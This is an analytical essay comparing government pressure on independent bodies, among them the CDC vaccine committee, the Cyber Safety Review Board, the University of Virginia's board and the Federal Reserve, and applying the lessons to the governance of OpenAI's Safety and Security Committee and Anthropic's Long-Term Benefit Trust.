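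Members of Congress complained more than the dismissed board members did. SC Media reported that Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, wanted the investigation finished quickly. A week after the dismissals, TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* found that most had said nothing publicly. They may have been afraid, bound by confidentiality, or hoping to return.

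There is only weak evidence that the administration wanted to stop this particular inquiry. Huffman's memo covered every advisory committee in the department, including the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The administration could have ended a single investigation with a narrower measure, and the memo might simply reflect dislike of the previous administration's committees.

The board also never came to act for the government, since it made no findings after January 2025. Inaction is a different danger from conversion. In the five-member example, an empty seat strengthened the default outcome. When a board investigates, the default is that it publishes nothing, so a government that dislikes an inquiry gains as much from empty seats as from friendly members.

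### The University of Virginia's governing board

Virginia's governor appoints the University of Virginia's 17-member governing board, the Board of Visitors. The Trump administration could not appoint board members, but it could investigate the university under civil rights law and threaten its federal funding.

In March 2025 the University of Virginia's board voted to close the university's diversity office. In the following months the Justice Department wrote to the university about its admissions and questioned whether it had really ended its diversity programmes. On 26 June The New York Times reported that department officials had demanded that the university's president, James Ryan, resign to help settle the investigation. Ryan announced his resignation the next day. He wrote that he could not fight the federal government to save his own job when employees might lose their jobs, researchers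 their funding and students their financial aid or visas. He had already planned to leave a year later.

Accounts conflict over who required the resignation. Harmeet Dhillon, who headed the department's civil rights division, said publicly that she lacked confidence in Ryan's willingness to dismantle the diversity programmes. In November 2025 the board's head, Rachel Sheridan, gave the faculty senate a similar account of the department's position. Ryan replied in a letter that people acting for the university had told him the department would punish the university severely unless he resigned. He also accused the board of being dishonest about its own role.

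Perhaps the department demanded the resignation and the board passed the message on. But Glenn Youngkin, a Republican governor who also opposed diversity programmes, had appointed most of the members, and some of them may have wanted a new president anyway. In that case the department would only have had to express its displeasure to give the board a reason to do something it already favoured. The public record doesn't show which happened, partly because the board never held a public vote on whether to dismiss Ryan.

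In October 2025 the university declined a White House "compact" that offered favourable treatment in federal funding in return for broad policy commitments. Five days later it signed an agreement with the Justice Department to follow the department's guidance on discrimination and report on its compliance. The agreement imposed no fine or outside monitor.

Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, won the governorship in November 2025 and asked the board to wait until she took office before choosing a new president. The board chose one in December anyway. In January 2026, Spanberger appointed a large group of new members, using the same appointment power that had given Youngkin his majority.

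This case is probably the closest of the four to a private AI developer's position. The administration couldn't appoint or dismiss the board, so it pressured the institution instead, and much of the threatened harm would have fallen on people who had no say in the decision.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

Removal protection for members of US commissions largely goes back to 1933, when President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because they disagreed about policy. The statute let a president dismiss commissioners for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt claimed none of these. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled for the estate and upheld the restriction.

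Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress created many more agencies after that ruling, assuming they would have some independence from the White House. The Court began to narrow the precedent during Trump's first term. In 2020, for example, it held that a president could dismiss a consumer finance agency's single director at will. In May 2025 it let Trump keep two other officials out of office while their lawsuits continued, but set the Federal Reserve apart as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*.

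Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, writing to them that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. They sued. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement under the 1935 precedent, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. Bedoya had left the lawsuit to look for other work.

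On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the FTC's removal protection was unconstitutional. It expressly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Presidents can now dismiss the heads of such agencies without giving a reason, though Fortune (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the one important exception.

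If the model of Calvert and colleagues is roughly right, few dismissals should follow from this ruling. A commissioner who knows the president can legally dismiss her has more reason to avoid decisions that would provoke him. A decline in public conflict at the FTC could therefore mean its members have become less independent.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors has seven members with staggered 14-year terms, and by statute a president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump announced he was dismissing one member, Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038. He accused her of fraud for describing two properties as her main home on mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the Board. Cook denies fraud. Her lawyers have spoken of an "inadvertent error" and say she described one of the properties as a vacation home in other documents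 (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*).

No president had tried to remove a Fed governor before. Cook sued and won an injunction within weeks, so she kept her seat and her vote throughout. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left the injunction in place by five votes to four (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Cook*, 2026). The Court ruled on the narrow ground that Trump had not given Cook enough notice or a chance to respond to the accusation, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

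The Court did not decide whether false statements on a mortgage application, if Cook made them, would be cause for removal. According to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Cooked Trump's Efforts to Remove Fed Board Member Lisa Cook*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh stressed in a separate opinion that the answer would depend largely on facts that no court had yet established. In a footnote, the Court also explained that the administration could try again to remove Cook if it gave her notice and an opportunity to answer.

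In October 2026 the Trump administration tried again to remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. Trump set up a three-member "committee of inquiry", which includes his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, to recommend whether there is cause to remove her. Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that both sides asked the trial court in November to pause the lawsuit. Cook then declined to attend the committee's hearing, although White House officials had warned that it might draw conclusions against her if she stayed away. Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported that her lawyer called the panel a façade for a "predetermined decision".

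Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) reports that the hearing, first planned for early November, was moved to 14 December. At the end of 2026, Cook's protection therefore still depends on what the facts are and whether courts would accept them as cause. A president can't dismiss a governor simply for voting against his wishes, but he might be able to if he finds some other fault and follows the right procedure. Cook says Trump is doing this. In The Daily Record's *Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026), she calls the mortgage accusation a pretext and says she "refused to bow to political pressure".

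The mortgage fraud accusation against Cook could be true and still be a pretext. A president who cared mainly about mortgage fraud would pursue officials accused of it whether or not he liked their policies. Cook's lawyers argue similarly that Trump and a third of his cabinet reportedly did what she is accused of doing. They haven't shown that the cases are alike, but comparing how a government treats friends and opponents accused of the same offense is a good way to test its motive.

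### Pressure on Powell and the Fed's later decisions

Jerome Powell was the Fed's chairman until May 2026. Trump repeatedly insulted him, demanded much lower interest rates and threatened to dismiss him over the cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters. In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas and threatened to indict him over his testimony to Congress about the renovation. He said the real reason was that the Fed had refused to set rates as the president wanted.

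Powell stayed until his term as chairman ended, and Trump replaced him with Kevin Warsh. The Fed had cut its rate three times between September and December 2025, by 0.25 percentage points each time. Trump wanted cuts, but he had demanded much larger ones, and the job market had weakened. The cuts are therefore weak evidence of whether the pressure worked.

The Fed's rate rise in September 2026 is more informative. It came under a chairman Trump had appointed, against the president's known wishes and weeks before congressional elections. By the standard set out earlier, this is good but not conclusive evidence of actual independence. Some members could have wanted to prove that the Fed was independent, and refusing the government for that reason would also fail the test, but nothing reported about the decision points to this motive.

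Trump and some of his advisers blamed the wider rate-setting committee, which has 12 voting members. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports that Krishna Guha, an analyst at Evercore ISI, thinks Trump sees Warsh as "boxed in" by a hostile board. It also notes that Cook has always voted with the majority, so removing her wouldn't by itself have reversed any past decisions. But it would have opened a seat on the seven-member Board. A US president who gains enough seats there can also influence the regional banks, because the Board must approve the banks' presidents, some of whom vote on interest rates.

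The pressure on Cook could also influence other members. She has spent more than a year in litigation fighting dismissal, and the administration has asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against her. A colleague less willing to endure this might avoid drawing attention. The September vote suggests that any such effect wasn't strong enough to change the outcome, but nobody outside the Fed can tell how much the members considered the risk of similar treatment.

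### The argument for presidential control

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion in *Slaughter*, argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, and that voters can't hold him responsible for how officials use it if he can't dismiss them. According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*, Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work but may not "foist" them on the president. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, defends the ruling on similar grounds.

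This argument is strong for a body like the FTC, which can investigate companies and take them to court. Few voters know its commissioners' names, and none can vote them out if they use those powers badly. An official who ignores an elected president may also be following an industry, a professional group or a private ideology rather than the evidence. The charge that ACIP's former members were too close to drug companies, whether or not it is fair, is an example of this concern.

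Defenders of independent agencies reply that voters also elect Congress, which passed the removal protections, and that presidents signed them into law. A voter may reasonably want officials to keep applying a statute after the president loses interest in it. Before the ruling, Slaughter told NPR that it was vital for the Court to preserve her agency's independence. The three liberal justices dissented from the ruling.

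The Federal Reserve is an awkward case for the majority's reasoning. If accountability requires that a president can dismiss anyone who uses executive power, it isn't obvious why people who regulate banks and set interest rates should be exempt. Roberts answered that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and gave the Fed as an example. The Court had earlier connected the Fed to the first national banks of the United States, which gives the exemption a historical basis. A critic could still say that the Court first decided that markets need an independent Fed and then looked for a way to protect it.

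The accountability argument also works best when a president acts openly. Voters can see Trump dismiss an FTC commissioner and judge him for it. That is harder when a president's officials hint that a university should find new leadership, especially if the board and the department disagree about who asked for what. Anyone who accepts Roberts's reasoning therefore has a reason to object to informal pressure, which lets a government control a decision without taking responsibility for it.

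Democratic control does not require a government to choose the experts who advise it. The CDC's director could already reject ACIP's recommendations. Kennedy could have left the old members in place and let them publish their view, and the director could have rejected it and explained why. Elected officials and their appointees would still have made the final decision, and the public would have known what the experts thought.

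### Why the Fed held and the others changed quickly

Removal protection seems to have helped the Fed, but the written rule alone can't explain much. FTC commissioners had a comparable rule, backed by a Supreme Court precedent, and Slaughter still lost her seat in March 2025. The courts were willing to enforce Cook's protection but not Slaughter's. This fits Hanretty and Koop's finding that the rule of law matters alongside a regulator's formal independence, although here the same court treated two bodies differently on the same day.

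It also mattered that Cook kept her seat during the lawsuit. ACIP's new members held three meetings before Murphy suspended them, nine months after their predecessors were dismissed. The Cyber Safety Review Board's members don't seem to have gone to court. A member reinstated after two years can't cast the votes she missed. If a safety board decides on a model's release within weeks, a remedy that comes after the release would do almost nothing to protect that decision.

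Kennedy and Huffman could each replace or dismiss a whole body at once, but Trump could not do this to the Fed. Its governors' terms end in different years, and the Senate must confirm new governors. The chairman he chose has only one of the 12 votes on interest rates, and five belong to presidents of regional banks, whom he doesn't appoint.

Funding may explain part of the contrast with Virginia. The Fed pays its own expenses from its earnings, so Trump couldn't threaten its budget, while the university depended on federal research grants and student aid. Ryan's explanation also suggests a weakness in the idea that principled people have high breaking points. A leader who would accept losing his own job may still give in when the government threatens thousands of colleagues and students, and this threat works better the more he cares about them.

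We can't tell from these four cases how much each difference mattered, because the Fed had nearly all the advantages at once: legal protection, staggered terms, its own income, great prestige and financial markets that would react badly to its capture. The FTC is a partial comparison, since it had legal protection and staggered terms but not the Fed's other advantages, and it lost its independence. But the Court treated the two differently partly because of the Fed's history, so we can't separate the effect of prestige from that of law. A more useful comparison would be a less famous body that kept both its legal protection and its own income under the same administration.

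The people involved also made different choices. Cook fought, Bedoya left his lawsuit to find work, and Ryan resigned. We don't know what the Fed would have done if Cook had resigned in August 2025, or what the University of Virginia would have done if Ryan had refused to leave. The government may also have cared intensely about vaccines and interest rates and hardly at all about a cybersecurity review. As with the earlier case histories, we can't tell from these four how many other bodies gave in quietly.

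| Body | Main lever | Speed | Resistance | Later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIP | Dismissal of all 17 members and new appointments | First replacements within two days | Medical groups sued; a judge suspended 13 new members after nine months | Weaker COVID-19 and hepatitis B recommendations, now suspended; no meetings since December 2025 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Dismissal of all members | One day | Complaints in Congress; most members silent | No known findings on Salt Typhoon |
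| University of Virginia board | Civil rights investigation and threats to funding | A few months | Ryan resigned and later disputed the board's account | Declined the White House compact, but signed an agreement with the Justice Department |
| Federal Reserve | Attempted dismissal of Cook, threat to indict Powell, appointment of a new chairman | No governor removed after more than 15 months | Cook sued and kept her seat; Powell objected publicly | Three small rate cuts in late 2025; a rise in September 2026 against Trump's wishes |

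## What the AI developers' governing documents say

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. could replace the whole federal vaccine committee because he had the legal power to choose its members. No US official has that power over OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. To find out what officials could do instead, we can check each company's published rules for who appoints members, who can remove them, how long they serve, what they can block, what information they get, whether they may publish it, and who can abolish the body.

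### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, it appointed four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five technical and policy staff, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company they were reviewing. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and send recommendations to the full board. OpenAI promised to publish an update on the recommendations it adopted, which left it free not to disclose those it rejected.

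The company reorganised the committee that September. Altman and the staff members left. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone, all of them directors. OpenAI said its executives would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. Christiano joined in 2026, so the committee has five members if nobody has left since.

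Under these rules, a model is released unless someone stops it, so empty seats and abstentions help officials who want a release, as in the five-member example. If the SSC decides by a majority of all its members, three of the five must agree to hold a model back.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a release but can't order one, and the company's executives and directors can also hold a model back. A government that wants a delay therefore needs to persuade only one of these groups, whereas a release requires all of them to go along. The SSC offers no protection against a government that demands too much caution.

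Many decisions that matter to a government don't involve a release. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, was about what the military could do with models the company already sold. A committee whose strongest power is to delay a release might never vote on such a question, even if it reviews the company's safety practices more generally.

Outsiders also learn little about how the committee uses its power. In late 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever delayed a model, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Like the University of Hong Kong's secret ballot, this confidentiality can protect members who gave in to pressure as well as those who resisted it.

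The members sit on the committee as directors of the OpenAI Foundation, so their position depends on the Foundation's board, and a US board can normally reorganise or dissolve its own committees. The Foundation has a great deal of formal power over the company because it appoints and can remove the company's directors, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. In late 2025, D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone all sat on both boards. A committee member who sits on both boards hears about a model's dangers through the committee and about the cost of delaying the model, including any lost government contracts, through the company's board.

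### California's memorandum

OpenAI's directors no longer have complete control over the committee, because in 2025 the company needed California and Delaware to consent to its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation while keeping the nonprofit in charge. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit was headquartered in California and chartered in Delaware, so officials in either state could have sued to stop the plan.

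After an investigation of about a year and a half, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced on 28 October 2025 that he had won concessions from OpenAI. According to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the company would use its charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California.

The memorandum of understanding between Bonta and OpenAI turned the promise about safety into rules for the SSC. The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation who does not sit on the company's board. The chair may attend that board's meetings as a non-voting observer and see the safety information it receives. This lets the chair notice if executives tell the board something different from what they told the committee.

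Delaware's attorney general obtained similar terms on the same day. When OpenAI's directors decide a safety question, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These terms protect the SSC from OpenAI. If the White House wanted the committee abolished and the directors were willing, the directors would have to explain themselves to two state officials, either of whom could sue. In that respect the terms are firmer than the White House Accord, which is voluntary.

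The same terms give state officials leverage over the committee, because "prioritise safety" can mean many things and an attorney general has a lot of discretion over when to accuse a company of breaking such a promise. Suppose the SSC finds a model safe, but an attorney general running for re-election wants it held back. Instead of ordering a delay, he can write to ask whether OpenAI is honouring the memorandum, and the committee's lawyers will recognise the implied threat to sue. If the members delay the model because they fear a lawsuit, and not because of his evidence, they have given in to informal pressure, even though the letter looks like ordinary enforcement.

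OpenAI's promise to stay in California shows that officials bargained for more than safety. Keeping a large employer is a legitimate aim for a state, but a later attorney general might enforce the safety terms less strictly if the company threatened to leave. This is speculation, since neither side has published an account of what it gave up and what it got in return.

On balance, the memorandum probably makes the SSC more independent. The strongest pressure to release models or drop limits on them is likely to come from the federal government, which awards contracts and commands the armed forces, while the memorandum gives leverage to the states. When the two governments disagree, the committee can cite the demands of one to resist the other. European regulators seem to get similar protection from operating under several veto players. The SSC would lose this protection if California and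 the federal government wanted the same thing.

### The dismissal that lasted five days

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its greatest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason (Fortune, 2026). The board's legal position was strong because, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains, its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

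Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its main investor. Microsoft and OpenAI's venture capital backers pressed for Altman's return, and many employees held valuable equity. Five days later he was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. D'Angelo, who had also voted for the dismissal, kept his seat and joined the SSC the following year.

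No government took part in the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023, so it isn't direct evidence about official pressure. It does show how a board with full legal authority can lose, because the directors could dismiss Altman but couldn't make anyone work for the company without him. An official who can threaten the staff's visas or the value of their shares may therefore never need to contact the board. The directors also explained their decision badly. Employees might have supported a board that showed them test results from a dangerous model, so the dispute is weak evidence about how they would respond to a clear safety finding.

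Governments were involved in a comparable dispute at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories. Seven US states, several of which had laws against boycotts of Israel, withdrew almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings from Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried, who thought the board arrangement ill-considered, told Fortune that its members could do whatever they wanted, "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever", because nobody could easily remove them.

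The states could not punish the independent board, so they punished the owner, Unilever, which sold the Israeli business to a local company in 2022 over the board's objections. The board's protection against removal worked as written, and its members kept their seats, but this didn't prevent the sale because Unilever controlled what the board was trying to protect.

Anyone who wants strong safety boards should answer Fried's complaint. Members who can't be dismissed may be foolish as well as brave, and their mistakes can hurt other people. Anthropic tried to address this by letting some people overrule the Trust. According to TIME, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent the days after Altman's dismissal telling worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic.

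### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October 2026 set out five classes of common stock, only one of which most investors can buy. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains the classes using a later amended version of the statement.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One vote per share on general matters, 49.9% of the total |
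| F | A company set up by the seven founders | The other 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote normally decides who gets the three board seats that the Trust doesn't fill and whether general shareholder resolutions pass. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that selling more Class A shares doesn't reduce this percentage. Each founder still with the company has one vote on how to cast the founders' votes, so four of the seven can decide. If no majority of them agrees, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

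Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, but it can do so only through the directors it elects. According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If the directors refused to block a model the trustees thought too dangerous, the trustees could replace them, but the model might be on sale for months before they had found and vetted new directors.

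So the Trust's influence over an urgent decision depends on having directors who already share its view and on keeping its seats full. According to the commentator loops, the board shortly before the filing had three directors chosen by the Trust, three chosen by others, and one vacancy. The vacancy was one of the Trust's seats, empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026. Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

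For at least four months, then, the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but had not done so. If its three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, Amodei would have decided. No official caused this, but it would have helped any official who wanted a release. The Trust had also been slow to fill a seat before. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier critique, criticized it for not replacing the director Luke Muehlhauser after he left.

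Under the certificate that loops read, Anthropic had to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. A right like this would be useful if a government tried to take over a model, because the trustees would know about the transfer in advance.

### Is the Trust powerless?

In 2024 *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that the company's investors could simply switch the Trust off. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* relied on a description by the lawyers who had helped to design it, published as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). There were three ways to change the Trust's terms:

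- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

The third route was a problem because Anthropic had not said how large the supermajority was, so outsiders could not tell whether two or three big investors might be enough. The designers, who called the whole arrangement "a kind of modest experiment", defended the route as a failsafe against the trustees and said that the required share would grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

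Another concern was that long-standing stockholders could sue to enforce the Trust's terms. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* partly withdrew this objection after an independent person explained that such rights are normal in Delaware and matter only if the Trust breaks its own rules. It kept the complaint that Anthropic boasted of the Trust without giving outsiders the means to judge it.

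Anthropic's filing addresses part of the criticism. The Trust's right to elect a majority of the board is now in a public document that investors can sue over. The strategic partners' Class N shares carry no general vote, and the public's Class A shares can't outvote the founders, so an alliance of outside investors looks much less dangerous than in 2024. The people who can overrule the Trust are now insiders. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can do so together, presumably through the employees' Class E shares.

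In 2023 OpenAI's staff overturned their board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have something closer to a formal version of that power, but they can use it only together with the founders.

This override could help or hurt, depending on whom a government wins over first. If officials won over three of the five trustees, and the trustees decide by majority, those three could gradually fill four of the seven board seats with people who would do what the government wanted. The founders and employees could then protect the company by overruling the Trust, which is what the failsafe is for. But if officials threatened the company's contracts until the founders wanted to give in, and only the trustees resisted, the founders could ask the employees to help them overrule the Trust.

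The second possibility seems more likely. The founders have huge shareholdings, and two of them run the company and negotiate with its customers, so government pressure affects them long before it affects the trustees. But they would still need the employees to agree, and the employees might refuse. A government that wanted to weaken the Trust legally would have to satisfy two groups with different interests, which protects the Trust better than one group would. That protection is weaker if the employees' savings are in the same shares that the government is threatening.

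Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure. Once most of them have left, their special share will lapse and the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Companies once used staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers, and they have helped the Federal Reserve resist President Trump. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T share, the company's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. But a purpose as broad as the long-term benefit of humanity would be hard to enforce against such a person, because a government that wants a model released can usually argue that humanity would benefit.

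### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* set out one-year terms for trustees in 2023, but some have served much longer. Anthropic reported that founding trustees Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson were leaving as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is the only founding trustee left.

Based on the company's announcements, the Trust appears to have five current members: Shah, who has worked mainly in global health; Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. If nobody has left without an announcement, the Trust has the number of members it should.

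Letting the trustees pick their own successors keeps officials out of the choice, but the five trustees may come to prefer colleagues who are easy to work with. That could count against a trustee who repeatedly confronts the government on the Trust's behalf.

Mowshowitz thinks the Trust's membership makes it look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF* calls the Trust weak and opaque, and objects that at least one director it chose has shown no concern about existential risk. These are opinions, but most of the trustees did build their reputations outside AI research. When officials say that a model is safe enough to release, trustees without technical knowledge have to rely on someone else's judgment, and the company's own staff are the easiest people to consult.

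Governance experience, however, may be more valuable than technical skill for resisting a government. A judge or a central banker knows how to write down an unwelcome conclusion and defend it in public. The ideal group would include people with governance experience and people with technical skill. OpenAI's committee comes closer to this, because Kolter and Christiano are both researchers in the field.

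Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members at the time of the filing, according to The Standard. They were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's first White House. loops lists both among the directors elected by the Trust. If the two disagree, the committee has no majority, so an official who wants to prevent it from acting needs to win over only one of them. Adding a third member would remove that weakness.

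People can also be exposed to government pressure without holding a government job, as Narasimhan is. His other company, Novartis, depends on regulators to approve its medicines and on public programmes to pay for many of them. Nobody has suggested that officials have used this dependence to influence his work at Anthropic, but a threat against Novartis would put pressure on him without involving Anthropic.

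### Members with government ties

Several members of these bodies have held public office or advised officials. That experience may help them tell a serious request from bluster and judge secret intelligence, but they may also have a reason to please the government. Looking at what each member could lose helps in weighing this benefit against that risk.

Bernanke has little to lose by opposing the government. Presidents of both parties appointed him chair of the Federal Reserve, which he left in 2014, and he is unlikely to want another public post. In January 2026 he joined other former Fed chairs in publicly condemning the criminal investigation of Jerome Powell. Few company trustees have recently opposed the sitting administration under their own names. But his statement concerned his old institution, so we can't assume that he would feel as strongly about AI.

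Nakasone's record supports both readings more equally. He led the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command until early 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. He probably understands cyberattacks better than anyone else on the SSC, and cyber risk is one of the main reasons to hold a model back. But he spent his career inside the institutions that would most like to use such a model, and as a retired general he remains subject to military law. OpenAI also said in 2024 that the committee would consult Rob Joyce and John Carlin, both former cybersecurity officials. A committee that hears from several people with similar careers may adopt the security agencies' view of a question even if no one pressures it to.

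Fontaine once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy and now heads the Center for a New American Security in Washington. His think tank is useful only if officials listen to it, so they could hurt him by not returning its calls. That would be a small punishment for one refusal, but it would matter more if he expected to need those officials for years.

Liddell served in the current president's earlier administration. He joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and the appointment could naturally be seen as an attempt to calm the administration. A director whom officials trust could help Anthropic refuse them without a public fight. He could also sincerely advise the other directors, from knowledge, about what the White House will not accept. That advice could lead the board to avoid decisions the White House would oppose, an effect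 known as anticipated reactions, without any disloyalty on Liddell's part.

Christiano's position is the most unusual because he holds a post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, while serving on the Foundation's board and the SSC. His terms require him to recuse himself from some matters. He gave up his place as one of Anthropic's first trustees in April 2024, when he joined the centre's predecessor.

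A recusal can protect either employer. Christiano could stay out of the government's work on OpenAI, which would make the public safer from favouritism and take nothing from the SSC. But if he stays out of the SSC's decisions whenever the federal government has an interest, the committee loses one of its best-qualified members just when it faces pressure. Four of its five members would then decide whether to stop a release, and three would still have to agree if the rule counts all the seats.

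Recusal also covers only decisions. As a federal employee, Christiano would have superiors who could make him worry about his job without mentioning OpenAI. In his favour, he has spent years publishing arguments about how AI could go catastrophically wrong, so his colleagues would notice a sudden change of view. He also has an established reputation and could easily find other work, which is probably a good defence under the model of bribes and threats. The conflict is still real, and the simplest solution would be for him to give up one of the posts, as he did in 2024.

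Counting career moves, as studies of European regulators do, is too crude for a committee of five because it would give Bernanke and Liddell similar scores. It may be reasonable across many bodies, where differences between people average out.

### What other developers publish

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have published frameworks for dealing with dangerous capabilities, but none appears to have an outside body like the Trust or a committee with the SSC's published power to stop a release. In their 2025 frameworks, Google sent such decisions to internal councils, Microsoft to its executive officers or their delegates, and Meta to senior managers. xAI made specific employees responsible for specific risks. Officials who want to influence a release at one of these companies can approach management directly, and no separate body has to explain afterwards why it agreed.

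Meta has created an independent trust, though not for AI safety. The trust funds and supports the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. An amendment published by the Oversight Board (2023) shows that the trustees can change the trust's terms only with the consent of Meta and of a professional trustee company. Under this clause, Meta can block a change but can't rewrite the terms alone. The agreement is public, so anyone can check the rule. A safety trust could adopt a similar consent rule and publish its agreement.

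| Question | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's Trust | Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (2025 frameworks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members? | The Foundation's board | The sitting trustees | Management |
| How long do they serve? | No fixed term known | One year, renewable (2023 terms) | As long as they hold their jobs |
| What can they block? | A model's release | Nothing directly; they elect and remove four of seven directors | Depends on management |
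| What information do they get? | Briefings on major models; the chair can observe the company's board | Advance notice of some major actions | Internal reports |
| Can they publish their findings? | The company decides | No such right known | The company decides |
| Who can abolish or overrule them? | The Foundation's board, though California or Delaware could sue | The founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the filing | Management |
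| Which government has a formal hold? | California and Delaware | None known | None known |

The biggest gap in the table is that neither the SSC nor the Trust has a known right to publish its conclusions. A member overruled by officials or executives can resign but may be unable to explain why, while the Pentagon, the White House or a state attorney general can comment freely. A rule against releasing a model before the body has published its finding, with dangerous details removed, would make it harder to reverse a conclusion quietly.

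### Behaviour the rules don't cover

AI developers may have unwritten customs, like that of Argentina's central bank, whose governors offered to resign whenever the finance minister changed. OpenAI's executives may send the SSC a model only when they know the committee will agree, or they may learn of its objections early and fix the problems. The committee would have the same record of no delays in either case.

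Side agreements can also change the meaning of a public rule. Before Anthropic's filing, loops found references to an unpublished voting agreement that the Trust had signed and that might have bound it to choose directors in a particular way. Until outsiders can read such an agreement, they can't be sure that the trustees are as free to choose directors as the share certificate suggests.

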